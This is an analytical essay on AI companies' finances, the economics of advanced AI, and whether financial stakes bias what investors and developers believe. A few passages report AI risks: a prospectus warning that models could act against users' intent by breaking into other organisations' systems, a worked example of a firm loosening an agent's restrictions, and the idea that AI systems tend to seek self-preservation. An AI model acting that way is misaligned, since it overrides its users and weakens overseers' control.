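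OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), compared with Anthropic's $17 billion. Its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of September, which is compatible with the quarterly figure because sales grew quickly during the quarter. But the run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal target, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). People familiar with the matter largely blamed the poor reception of a new model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI has told investors that its revenue could reach $105 billion in 2027. If sales rose steadily from the November level, the run rate would have to reach about $160 billion by the end of that year.

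OpenAI's finances differ from Anthropic's partly because of ChatGPT's free users. By April 2026, about 900 million people used ChatGPT each week and most paid nothing, AI Central reports, but OpenAI still had to pay for the computing they used. It has begun to show them advertisements, which bring in about $3 billion a year at the current rate, or just over $3 per weekly user. Business customers now provide most of OpenAI's revenue, up from 30% in earlier periods, according to *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* (Ryan, 2026). Its finances may therefore become more like Anthropic's, though it will still have to pay for the free service.

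OpenAI doesn't expect to break even soon. Documents from the spring of 2026 projected a loss of $85 billion in 2028 and no positive cash flow until after 2030, according to AI Central. A few months earlier, The Decoder had reported a planned loss of $47 billion for 2028, although the two figures may not measure the same thing. OpenAI is on course to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it forecast in February, and expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027.

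OpenAI reported more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. If that is all cash and spending continues as planned, about $80 billion would remain at the end of 2027, slightly less than the loss the company projects for 2028. So it will probably need new money by 2028, even if nothing goes wrong.

A stock market listing would be one way to raise the money, but OpenAI has repeatedly put this off. It filed confidentially in June 2026, but that month its chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). In September, as safety concerns grew, he told Fortune that the company wouldn't rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). By December the expected date was the first half of 2027, and OpenAI had lowered the target valuation for its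 private fundraising from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it had hoped (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). NTV reports that OpenAI had so far raised $11 billion of the $20 billion it wanted.

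## Would highly advanced AI be commercially viable?

The financial accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic reflect sales of AI that people still direct and check. A system that could do most human work might be a far better or much worse product. Sceptics argue that nobody knows how to make money from it, that customers won't trust it, or that people will have no wages left to buy what it makes. Others think it would earn a fortune but expect the builder to keep the system to itself or governments to take the proceeds.

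### The charge that AGI has no business model

In 2019 the journalist Connie Loizos asked Sam Altman how OpenAI would make money. He replied that "we have no idea how we may one day generate revenue". OpenAI had made investors only a "soft promise" that, once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. Merchant (2024), in *AI Generated Business*, a report for the AI Now Institute, argues from this exchange that OpenAI began with no business model and instead offered investors the prospect of AGI, by which he means AI that can do whatever a human can.

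Merchant argues that AI companies hurriedly put together their business models after ChatGPT became popular, and that talk of AGI helped them raise money, recruit staff and sell to businesses. This claim is narrower than the slogan "AGI has no business model", because he doesn't argue that a working AGI could never earn anything.

When he wrote, OpenAI was projecting annualized revenue of $3.4 billion, and Anthropic said it was on track for $850 million in 2024, though it earned less than half of that. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The companies can clearly charge for AI now, even if they rarely profit from it.

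That revenue comes from systems that fall short of Merchant's AGI, so it is weak evidence of what AGI itself would earn. Buyers would presumably pay more for a system that could do a whole job, unless several firms sold equally good ones and competed the price down. Buyers also need to benefit. The Los Angeles Times quotes Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo, who says AI has delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". Savings from AI might not appear in profits if companies pass them on to their customers, but companies that see no benefit will eventually stop paying.

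Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but investors keep funding AGI because its promise is too vague and too far in the future for anyone to check. The paper is a theoretical analysis of public statements and doesn't measure how investors responded to them. Its argument is partly right about today's valuations, which depend heavily on cash that the companies would earn more than ten years from now. But investors also react to results they can check. OpenAI had to lower the valuation it was seeking in late 2026, when its sales were below target.

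### Would buyers reject AI that nobody can control?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that poorly controlled AI would be too error-prone to make business sense. A company that let an unreliable system run its accounts or factory would lose money, so buyers would demand control and developers would have to supply it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect markets to remove every danger, and they spend much of the essay on policies to make society more resilient.

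Self-driving cars show how an accident can threaten an AI product's commercial viability. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later stopped funding the service. The harm and the company responsible were easy to identify, and a regulator had the power to act.

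Buyers are much worse at detecting rare faults. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 jobs has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a trial of 1,000 jobs, but will appear about 100 times in a million jobs after the sale. Some faults may also stay hidden until a system has more freedom to act. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes the company's warning that models could act against a user's intent, for example by getting into other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic also warns that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate". A prospectus lists possible risks, so these warnings don't show how common such faults are.

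Buyers also have little reason to reject a system whose faults hurt someone else. Suppose a company can save $1 million a year by giving an AI agent fewer restrictions. The less restricted agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $300 million of damage, of which the company would have to pay $50 million. The company's expected cost is $0.5 million a year, so it loosens the restrictions, even though the total expected damage is $3 million a year, three times the saving.

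Misuse is harder still, because a model that helps a criminal is doing what its customer wants. Developers have a commercial reason to prevent misuse, since a scandal could drive away other customers, but a careless developer bears only part of the damage because its rivals share it. According to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026), Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's own business. Chakravorti criticises the prospectus for discussing risks to investors at length and saying little about the risks to everyone else.

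The market filter is therefore believable for faults that are frequent, visible and expensive for the buyer, but much less reliable for the rare accidents and deliberate attacks that worry people most about advanced AI.

### When checking becomes the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the cost of doing measurable work to fall towards the cost of the computing it uses. Checking the work still takes human time, which is limited. As AI improves, the gap widens between what it can do and what people can afford to verify. The paper sorts work into four kinds:

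| | People can afford to check the work | People can't afford to check the work |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the work cheaply | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| AI doesn't do the work cheaply | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Suppose a report takes an analyst ten hours at $60 an hour, or $600. If AI can write it and the analyst can check it in two hours, the check costs $120 and the buyer would pay up to $480 for the AI's part. If checking takes nine hours, the buyer would pay at most $60, however good the AI is. Checking time also limits how many reports the analyst can produce. At two hours per report instead of ten, the analyst can produce five times as many, and a faster AI wouldn't raise that number. In general, if checking takes a fraction *v* of the time the work used to take, each person's output can be at most 1/*v* times what it was.

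Catalini and colleagues think chat, images and short pieces of code were the first popular AI products because a person can check them in seconds. This is plausible, but developers also had the most training data for these kinds of work.

Checking AI's work could also get more expensive. People usually learn to judge work by doing the simpler parts of it, so companies that automate entry-level jobs will train fewer future experts. Meanwhile, today's experts help turn their own knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them.

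Some kinds of work are easier to check than this suggests. Automatic tests can check software, and a computer can verify a mathematical proof written in a formal language. A buyer could also inspect a sample of the work, as factories do. A second AI is a less reliable checker because it may miss the same errors as the first. If each misses 5% of errors, only 0.25% get past both when their mistakes are independent, but the full 5% do when they miss the same ones.

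A buyer can also skip the check. If the report has a 2% chance of containing a $3,000 error, the expected loss is $60, which is less than the $120 cost of checking. Catalini and colleagues call unverified use "privately rational" in such cases, and they expect competition to encourage it and hidden errors to build up across the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor predict nearly the opposite. Scarce checking limits how much reliable work AI can do, but it limits AI companies' sales only if buyers have to pay for the mistakes.

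If buyers have to pay, whoever can guarantee the work should earn more than whoever generates it. The paper predicts that profits will move towards trusted data, proof of where information came from, and insurance against errors. A developer could try to sell this insurance itself, since it sees its model's mistakes across many customers. But one flaw in the model could lead thousands of customers to claim at once, which is the kind of risk insurers least like to carry.

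### If machines replace wages, who buys the output?

The writer Martin Ford argues in *Rise of the Robots* (2015) that workers are also consumers, so an economy that replaces them with machines could run short of customers. AI companies would then be reducing demand for their own products by automating jobs.

Every dollar a business receives becomes somebody's income, as wages, profit, interest or rent, or as payments to suppliers, who divide it in the same way. If a company replaces $100 of wages with AI, that $100 goes to its owners, its customers or the AI company, and they can spend it. Total demand falls only if the people who gain the money spend less of it than the workers did and nobody borrows what they save.

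Suppose an economy's income is 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. Workers spend 95% of their income and owners spend half. Together they spend 77 and save 23, so businesses and the government can keep demand at 100 by borrowing those 23 and investing them. Now AI cuts wages to 20 and raises owners' income to 80. Households spend only 59 and save 41, so investment has to rise to 41 to keep demand at 100. If it rises only to 30, companies can't sell everything they make, and they cut production until income falls to about 73.

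Investment could well rise that much, because the AI build-out is itself investment and a surplus of savings lowers interest rates, which encourages more investment. But interest rates can't go far below zero, since savers would switch to cash. The government could also tax owners and give the money to people who have lost their wages. If it transferred 20 in the example, households would spend 68, and investment would need to be only 32.

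Ford's worry is most realistic if the transition is fast. A company that automates a job saves the worker's whole wage but loses only a tiny part of its own sales when that worker spends less, so companies could together cause a slump that none of them wanted. Lower interest rates and new taxes might come too late to prevent it.

If AI replaced most wages, different businesses would do well even if total demand held up. Data-centre builders and sellers of expensive goods would gain, while companies that sell cheap goods to millions of people would lose. Alphabet and Meta, two of the companies paying for AI, could lose part of their older business because they get most of their revenue from advertising, which depends on those people. Anthropic is less exposed because it sells mostly to businesses, although some of its customers sell to ordinary households.

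### Using the system instead of selling it

Altman's promise to ask the system for a return implied that OpenAI might earn more by using AGI than by selling access to it. In the commentator thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that AI builds better AI, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. However, a company could close the loop and still make its money by selling the results.

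A developer with a limited number of chips should use them wherever they earn the most. Suppose customers pay $5 for an hour of a chip's work, and the developer could earn $20 an hour by using the same chip for drug research or financial trading. It should start with its own projects. But it will use up the best ones, and once the next one would earn less than $5 an hour, it should use its remaining chips to serve customers. It would sell nothing to customers only if its own projects earned more than $5 an hour on every chip.

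A developer that sells its AI also doesn't have to build the factories and sales force that make a drug company hard to replace. Customers pay straight away, which matters to companies that need cash for computing. Customers also do most of the work of checking the results. If the developer competed with its customers instead, some of them would switch to its rivals.

Keeping a system private also has advantages. Rivals can't copy a model by training on its answers if they never see them. A developer that uses the system itself keeps the full value of what it makes, whereas if it sold access, competition could push the price down towards the running cost.

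Competition limits this advantage too, because rivals with equally good systems could take up the same projects. A developer only a few weeks ahead would have little time to profit from trading on better predictions. It could do better with inventions, since a drug patent typically lasts 20 years from filing and would protect the discovery long after other models caught up.

The developers already use their own systems heavily for research. According to KSAT, Anthropic says its models now contribute to its research and development. But this work mainly leads to better models for sale, and both Anthropic and OpenAI earn nearly all their revenue from other people's use of AI. Neither has shown that it could earn more by keeping its systems to itself. The evidence would be stronger if a developer held back its best model for a long time while its income from drugs, trading or its own software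 grew.

### Taxes, politics and the value of money

OpenAI's for-profit company told investors to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be hard to know what role money would play after AGI. It also warned them in the same notice that it might never make a profit and had no obligation to. The notice protected OpenAI legally if it put its mission ahead of its investors, so it is weak evidence that anyone there expected money to lose its value. Investors who took the warning literally would discount any gains that arrived after AGI, as bondholders would.

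Taxes are a more ordinary danger. Anthropic's prospectus lists AI-specific taxes among its risks, according to Hindustan Times. At an 8% cost of capital, the earlier investment of 100 with a 10% chance of returning 3,000 would just break even after a 29% tax on the gain. If investors expect such a tax, they may stop funding AI projects long before there are any gains to tax.

Governments can also hurt a developer without taxing it. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington in June 2026 to argue against an export control on its models. The same week, the Department of War said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models after a dispute over their military use. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Fortune that investors should have expected intervention in a technology powerful enough to frighten people.

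If the American government went further and nationalised a company, shareholders would probably get something back, because the constitution requires "just compensation" for property that the government takes. They could still lose most of the future gains they had paid for, especially if the government acted before those gains showed up in the share price.

A company could also promise part of its gains in advance. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed this in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). Under the clause, an AI company would commit to giving away a rising share of its profits if they ever reached a level that only a transformative breakthrough could explain. One illustrative schedule depends on the size of the world economy:

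| Part of annual profit, as a share of world output | Share the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

With a world economy of $100 trillion, a company that made $200 billion in profit in a year would give away $1 billion. A company that made $1.5 trillion would give away $109 billion, about 7% of its profit. The promise costs a company little when it signs, because profits on that scale are unlikely, and signing might make heavy taxes or nationalisation less attractive to politicians. But a company rich enough to owe $109 billion a year would have a strong reason to move its profits elsewhere or renegotiate, and perhaps the power to do so. The clause also wouldn't cover profits that went to chip makers or cloud companies that hadn't signed it.

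### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI had already adopted a stricter limit in 2019, when it created a for-profit company whose first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. OpenAI said any returns above the limit would belong to its original nonprofit, and that if it succeeded it expected to generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff.

A cap this high costs investors very little unless the company becomes enormously valuable. The investment that returned 3,000 on 100 pays 30 times the outlay, so a 100-fold cap wouldn't affect it. A 20-fold cap would make it a losing investment, because it needs a payoff of about 22 times the outlay to break even. Investors could therefore accept OpenAI's cap without believing in AGI.

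The cap could still have been worth a great deal to the nonprofit. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, thezvi relays a scenario based on the economist Anton Korinek's assumptions, in which OpenAI becomes worth $30.9 trillion. Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that, and the nonprofit most of the rest. thezvi agrees that nobody should value the company on such a projection.

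OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and shareholders now own ordinary stakes. The nonprofit received about 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, while Microsoft received 27%. In the $30.9 trillion scenario, 26% would be worth about $8 trillion, far less than the nonprofit would have received under the cap. At OpenAI's 2025 valuation of hundreds of billions of dollars, the nonprofit is probably better off under the new arrangement, because the old one paid it little until investors had reached their limits.

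Altman said in May 2025 that OpenAI's cap on investor returns had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not with many strong competitors. If he was right about the competition, returns above the cap had become less likely, and investors should have cared less about removing it. Yet investors in two earlier funding rounds had reportedly won the right to reclaim billions of dollars if OpenAI didn't restructure by certain deadlines. They may have thought extreme returns were still possible, or they may simply have wanted less nonprofit control and ordinary shares that they could value and sell.

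### AGI clauses in the Microsoft and Amazon deals

Microsoft's original agreement gave it rights to OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI reached AGI. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a financial test for this. OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profit, the maximum owed to its earliest investors. The terms then changed twice:

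| | Microsoft's licence | OpenAI's payments to Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | Ends at AGI | 20% of revenue |
| From October 2025 | Runs to 2032, including models made after AGI | 20% of revenue, until independent experts confirm AGI |
| From April 2026 | Runs to 2032, but no longer exclusive | Same percentage until 2030, with a cap on the total |

On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said their contractual definition of AGI was unchanged. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments to it would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison (2026) takes the phrase to mean that the contract's AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder also reports that the deal removed it. At the same time, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its sales of OpenAI's models.

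The $100 billion test tied the loss of Microsoft's rights to the money that early investors could expect to receive, so it mainly protected Microsoft from an early declaration of AGI. OpenAI projected no positive cash flow until after 2030, which made the test very hard to meet before then. The test is therefore not evidence of when Microsoft expected human-level AI.

In April, OpenAI gave up a provision of the October terms that would have ended its revenue-share payments to Microsoft once AGI was confirmed. At the $105 billion of revenue OpenAI has projected for 2027, Microsoft's 20% would be $21 billion. In return, OpenAI got a limit on the total payments and the freedom to sell all its products through other cloud companies, which it apparently valued more than the chance of an early AGI ruling. That might mean OpenAI thought such a ruling was unlikely or far off. It might also have wanted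 predictable costs before selling shares to the public, since few investors would want the company's share of revenue to depend on a panel's decision.

Under the reported terms of Amazon's deal with OpenAI, reaching AGI would have released money instead of ending rights. In February 2026, while the companies were still negotiating, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that $35 billion of the investment had an AGI condition. The final terms in Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) required Amazon to buy the remaining shares if OpenAI listed in the United States or met "specified milestones". They don't mention AGI, and GeekWire found that the milestone is blacked out in the public version of the contract.

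Altman's remark to CNBC that "we're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached" doesn't settle whether the milestone was AGI, because Amazon's clause would have started a payment, not stopped one. Amazon's announcement is better evidence. It said the $35 billion would follow "in the coming months when certain conditions are met", so both companies probably thought the milestone was close. If it was AGI, they must have defined the term much less strictly than Merchant does.

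Amazon has since paid the whole sum. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, it paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion some time after 30 June. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not say why it paid. The milestone would have obliged Amazon to buy all the remaining shares within five business days, so the payments in different quarters suggest that it bought at least some of them by choice. The contract let Amazon buy them at any time at the price fixed in February. By June Altman was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1 trillion, well above the February price, so Amazon had a good reason to buy whether or not it expected AGI.

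## Do financial stakes distort what investors and developers believe about AI?

Many of the most confident claims about AI come from people who own shares in AI companies or work for them. These insiders profit if others believe them, so critics often dismiss their claims. But insiders may also know more than anyone else, and the critics have interests of their own.

### Four reasons for a confident claim

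Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer announces that AGI will arrive within three years. There are four likely explanations:

- Better information: the engineer has used unreleased models and knows how fast they are improving.
- Selection: the engineer already expected AGI soon and took the job for that reason.
- Motivated belief: the engineer's salary and shares make it pleasant to expect AGI, so good news about it gets more attention than bad news.
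- Strategic talk: the engineer privately doubts the claim but makes it to attract investors, recruits or customers.

Several of these can be true of the same person. Only a strategic speaker doesn't believe the claim, but a sincere speaker can still be wrong. *Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) describes motivated belief as a usually unconscious trade-off between a belief's accuracy and its desirability.

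Selection can fill a company with people who expect AGI soon without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 engineers expect AGI soon, and 30% of them take jobs at frontier developers, compared with 5% of the other 800. The developers then employ 100 of these engineers, of whom 60 expect AGI soon, even though only a fifth of the profession does. If dozens of employees give an outsider the same forecast, their agreement mainly reflects who takes these jobs.

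Each explanation predicts something that an observer could in principle check:

| Explanation | What an observer should find |
|---|---|
| Better information | The insider's past predictions beat those of outsiders, who come round once they see the same evidence |
| Selection | The insider held the view before joining or investing |
| Motivated belief | The view gets stronger after the insider acquires the stake, and private decisions match it |
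| Strategic talk | Private forecasts or share sales contradict the public claim |

### Experiments on self-serving belief

Outsiders rarely see what an executive privately believes, but economists can give people a stake in a laboratory and test how it affects their beliefs. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, paired 98 business students as the two sides of a lawsuit over a road accident. Both sides read the same 27 pages about the case, in which the plaintiff wanted $100,000. Before negotiating, each student predicted the award made by a judge who had read the same material, and earned money or course credit for coming close.

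The judge had awarded $30,560. In the ordinary version of the experiment, students playing plaintiffs predicted an award $21,783 higher on average than students playing defendants did. Deliberate exaggeration can't easily explain this gap, because it reduced the student's reward. The gap was also expensive, since each side paid $5,000 in legal fees (in the game's currency) for every five minutes without a deal, and 35% of the pairs never reached one.

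When students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap shrank to $4,676 and only 4% of pairs failed to settle. In earlier work by the same team, telling students about the bias had not helped. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

Bénabou and Tirole report that in an earlier experiment, from 1995, the two sides disagreed much less when they learned their roles after reading the case instead of before. The bias seems to arise because people who already know which side they are on read the evidence differently. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information, and reports signs of it among real negotiators for teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

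The size of the effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment and again found fewer settlements when people knew their roles in advance. But the effect was much smaller, and their statistical comparison gave most weight to no effect. They still considered the replication successful because the results pointed the same way and biased weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the difference.

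An investor who studies a company before buying its shares is like the students who learned their roles late. This protection against bias ends with the first purchase, because the investor then reads all later news as an owner. Employees have a similar stake from their first day.

Other experiments resemble investing more closely. In one by Guy Mayraz, which Bénabou and Tirole describe, participants were randomly assigned to be "farmers" or "bakers" and forecast the price at which they would later trade. Their forecasts leaned towards the price that would benefit them, and the bias depended on how much money was at stake. In a survey of college students, those who learned they had underestimated average earnings by $1,000 raised their own expected earnings by $347, while those who learned they had overestimated by the same amount lowered theirs by only $159.

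Intelligence doesn't seem to protect people from believing what suits them. Bénabou and Tirole cite studies in which the people who scored highest on tests of reasoning and numeracy handled neutral questions better than others, but were more likely to explain away unwelcome evidence about climate change or gun control. AI researchers are good at building arguments, and that skill could help them defend a comfortable conclusion as well as correct it.

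### When a whole company believes

Motivated belief can spread through a group. Suppose a company's plan is failing, and each manager who keeps spending on it makes the eventual loss worse for everyone. A larger loss is more unpleasant to admit, so each manager's denial gives the others a stronger reason to deny it too. Bénabou and Tirole call this "mutually assured delusion". They expect it where people share a fate they can't easily escape, and where the bad outcome is rare but severe.

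They compare it with NASA before the Challenger and Columbia accidents, when engineers and managers came to treat worsening faults as normal. Accident reports are a biased sample, though, because investigators study organisations that failed and not confident ones whose gambles paid off.

The AI build-out partly fits this description. Developers, cloud companies and chip makers depend on one another through multi-year contracts, and a collapse in demand would hurt them all. But engineers can change jobs easily, and at least some of the companies' backers have prepared for bad news. Broadcom's guarantee on Anthropic's equipment deal, for example, suggests that the lenders had considered what would happen if Anthropic stopped paying.

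### Does owning AI shares change what people think about AI?

No published study appears to have given people a financial stake in AI and measured how their beliefs about it changed. Claims that AI money has corrupted a particular person's judgment are therefore extrapolations from research on other topics.

The closest evidence comes from politics. Before Israel's 2015 election, Jha and Shayo (*Valuing Peace*, 2019) randomly assigned 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters to a control group or to receive $50 or $100 of Israeli or Palestinian financial assets, or vouchers to buy them. Recipients could trade the assets for up to seven weeks. Participants answered questions about politics in a separate series of surveys, so that they wouldn't connect the questions to the trading.

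The assets changed how people voted. Support for right-wing parties, which were sceptical of peace negotiations, was 4 to 5 percentage points lower than the control group's 36%. Support for left-wing parties, which wanted to restart negotiations, was 4 to 6 points higher than the control group's 25%. The effect on voting intentions lasted at least a year.

Simple financial self-interest doesn't explain this result. Peace talks tend to raise share prices, so owners could profit from voting for them, but the effect was at least as strong among people whose holdings ended before election day. An endowment of $50 also had almost as large an effect as one of $100. Owners followed financial news more closely and came to expect larger economic benefits from peace. Jha and Shayo estimate that this expectation and greater attention to economic issues explain about 30% of the increase in support for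 peace initiatives.

The study therefore complicates the view that owning shares corrupts judgment, because owners may change their beliefs after learning things that other people ignore. Someone who buys AI shares might read more about AI, try more AI products and make better forecasts, or might simply start hoping that the price goes up.

A similar experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could give some people AI shares and others ordinary shares, end some of the holdings early, and ask everyone to predict things that will be known within a few months, such as test scores, sales or accidents. If the AI shareholders became more optimistic, greater accuracy would mean that owning the shares had informed them, and lower accuracy would mean that it had biased them.

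### Why prices follow the optimists

Even if nobody's judgment is biased, the price of AI shares can be higher than the average investor thinks they are worth. Investors who think a share is overpriced can push its price down by short selling, which means borrowing the share, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. In 1977 the economist Edward Miller pointed out that where short selling is difficult, pessimists can only avoid the share, so optimists set the price.

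More disagreement among investors can raise a share's price even if their average valuation stays the same. Suppose ten equal groups of investors value a share at $55, $65, $75 and so on up to $145, an average of $100, and each group can buy at most 30% of the shares. The three most optimistic groups buy 90% of them, and the fourth, which values the share at $115, buys the rest, so the price is $115. If opinions then spread out, so that the valuations run from $10 to $190 in steps of $20, the average is still $100 but the price rises to $130.

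There is evidence for this in the stock market. *Short-Sale Constraints, Differences of Opinion, and Overvaluation* reports significant overvaluation among shares that investors disagree about widely and cannot easily short. Investors disagree a lot about AI companies, and they cannot short a private company such as OpenAI in the usual way. Shares can also be hard to borrow soon after a listing, since founders and staff usually have to keep theirs for some months. A buyer may even pay more than they think a share is worth, hoping to sell it to a keener buyer.

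Optimists can keep a company's share price high only if they have enough money to buy all the shares on offer. Nobody could bet against OpenAI's shares, but it still had to lower its target valuation in late 2026 because too few investors would pay the higher price. Large fundraising rounds are therefore better evidence than small ones of how widely investors share a company's optimism. Government bonds are easier to bet against, so their prices should reflect doubters' views better, but bond yields did not provide clear evidence about transformative AI.

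### Claims that AGI is close

Developers know more than outsiders about what their next model can do. They have a much smaller advantage in predicting how quickly hospitals will adopt it, what rivals will charge or how governments will react. So an engineer's account of an unreleased model deserves more weight than the same engineer's forecast of how much money AGI will make.

Investors can sound certain about AGI without thinking it is likely. A venture that will probably fail can still be worth backing, as in the earlier example with a 10% chance of success, and its backers then have a good reason to speak as though it will succeed. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that venture capital treats uncertainty as an advantage, and that hype makes investors feel that an opportunity is about to disappear.

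Researchers have similar incentives. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, defines AI hype as claims about AI that lack empirical or rigorous theoretical support. She argues that funders who expect quick results encourage researchers to exaggerate how new their work is and downplay its problems. Her examples include the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on a popular image-recognition test, and Amazon, which she says misrepresented how police could use its facial-recognition software.

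Outsiders could expose both because they concerned existing products. Forecasts of AGI are much harder to check, as Belsunces Gonçalves argues. That makes strategic talk easier, but it doesn't show how common such talk is.

### Are warnings of catastrophe marketing?

Some critics think AI companies warn of catastrophe because it makes their products seem powerful. The idea is reasonable, and the warnings could also help large companies by encouraging rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But fear can also drive customers away and invite restrictions on the company that raised the alarm. Warnings in a share prospectus are even harder to interpret, because shareholders can sue a company that hid a known risk.

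Selection could explain developers' warnings about AI without any dishonesty on their part. People worried about dangerous AI before today's frontier developers existed, and some of them went to work on AI to make it safer. Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, has described safety as its purpose since it began in 2021. Such a company would probably issue warnings whether or not they helped sales.

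Developers who consider AI dangerous may also hold motivated beliefs, though this is less obvious than in the case of optimists. They need a reason to keep building it, and "someone less careful would build it otherwise" is a comforting one. Belsunces Gonçalves similarly criticizes technologists and investors for presenting extreme risk-taking as an ethical duty. The need for a justification would most likely distort developers' belief that their own company's participation helps, and their belief that AI is dangerous could still be entirely accurate.

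If AI companies' warnings about their models were mainly marketing, they should be most prominent where they attract customers and disappear where they hurt the company's interests. A company that told journalists its models were extremely dangerous but fought every rule that would limit them would fit this pattern well. But its insincerity would be weak evidence about whether the models are dangerous, just as cigarettes would still cause cancer if a tobacco company warned about them only to avoid lawsuits.

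### Denials, and what sceptics have at stake

One argument is that money leads people in AI to deny its risks. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) argues that AI researchers and executives have a conflict of interest because their careers, funding and shares depend on uninterrupted AI development. He compares them with tobacco companies that assured the public cigarettes were safe, and with oil companies that rejected concerns about the climate "despite knowing better". Those comparisons fit deliberate deception better than biased belief, since a company that knows better is lying. Yampolskiy also mentions that senior researchers contacted the people behind a paper on deliberately malicious AI because they worried it might harm the field's funding.

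Yampolskiy advocates work on AI safety, and his argument has its own selection problem. He defines sceptics as people who dismiss or doubt the consensus of the AI safety community. People who think AI is safe rarely join that community, so its consensus is weaker evidence about the risk than agreement among, say, randomly chosen computer scientists would be.

Denial of AI risk also predates most of the investment in AI. In 2009, when no frontier AI developer existed, a panel of the main American association of AI researchers was sceptical of an "intelligence explosion" and of humans losing control on a large scale. The panellists may have had careers to protect, but shares in trillion-dollar AI companies can't explain their view. Many people today may doubt the risk for the same reasons as the panellists.

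Sceptics of AGI and its profits have interests too. A writer who has predicted for years that AI will disappoint has a reputation, an audience and perhaps a book that depend on being right. Bénabou and Tirole explain that people can be biased even when they have no money involved, because evidence that they were right from the start also suggests that they have good judgment, which is pleasant to believe. Sceptics and believers usually have very different financial stakes, but their psychological stakes may be similar. The same bias can affect people who have spent years predicting catastrophe.

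### Surveys of industry and academic researchers

If working for a company made people more optimistic about AI, researchers in industry should be more optimistic than those in universities. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with experience in machine learning how far they agreed with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He defined AGI as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. The table shows the average answers to five of the statements.

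| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

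Industry respondents were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, as the conflict-of-interest argument would lead us to expect. But they were slightly less confident that existing methods would lead to AGI, and less hostile to safety work. Fewer than 20 respondents worked in industry, so these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The safety researchers differ from the other respondents on nearly everything. There were only about ten of them, and most came from a fellowship in AI safety, so selection probably explains much of the difference. Field also found that the least worried people knew the least about the ideas behind the worries. Of all respondents, 63% knew little or nothing of "instrumental convergence", the theory that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Some denial may therefore come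 from unfamiliarity, although people who find a worry unconvincing also have less reason to read about it.

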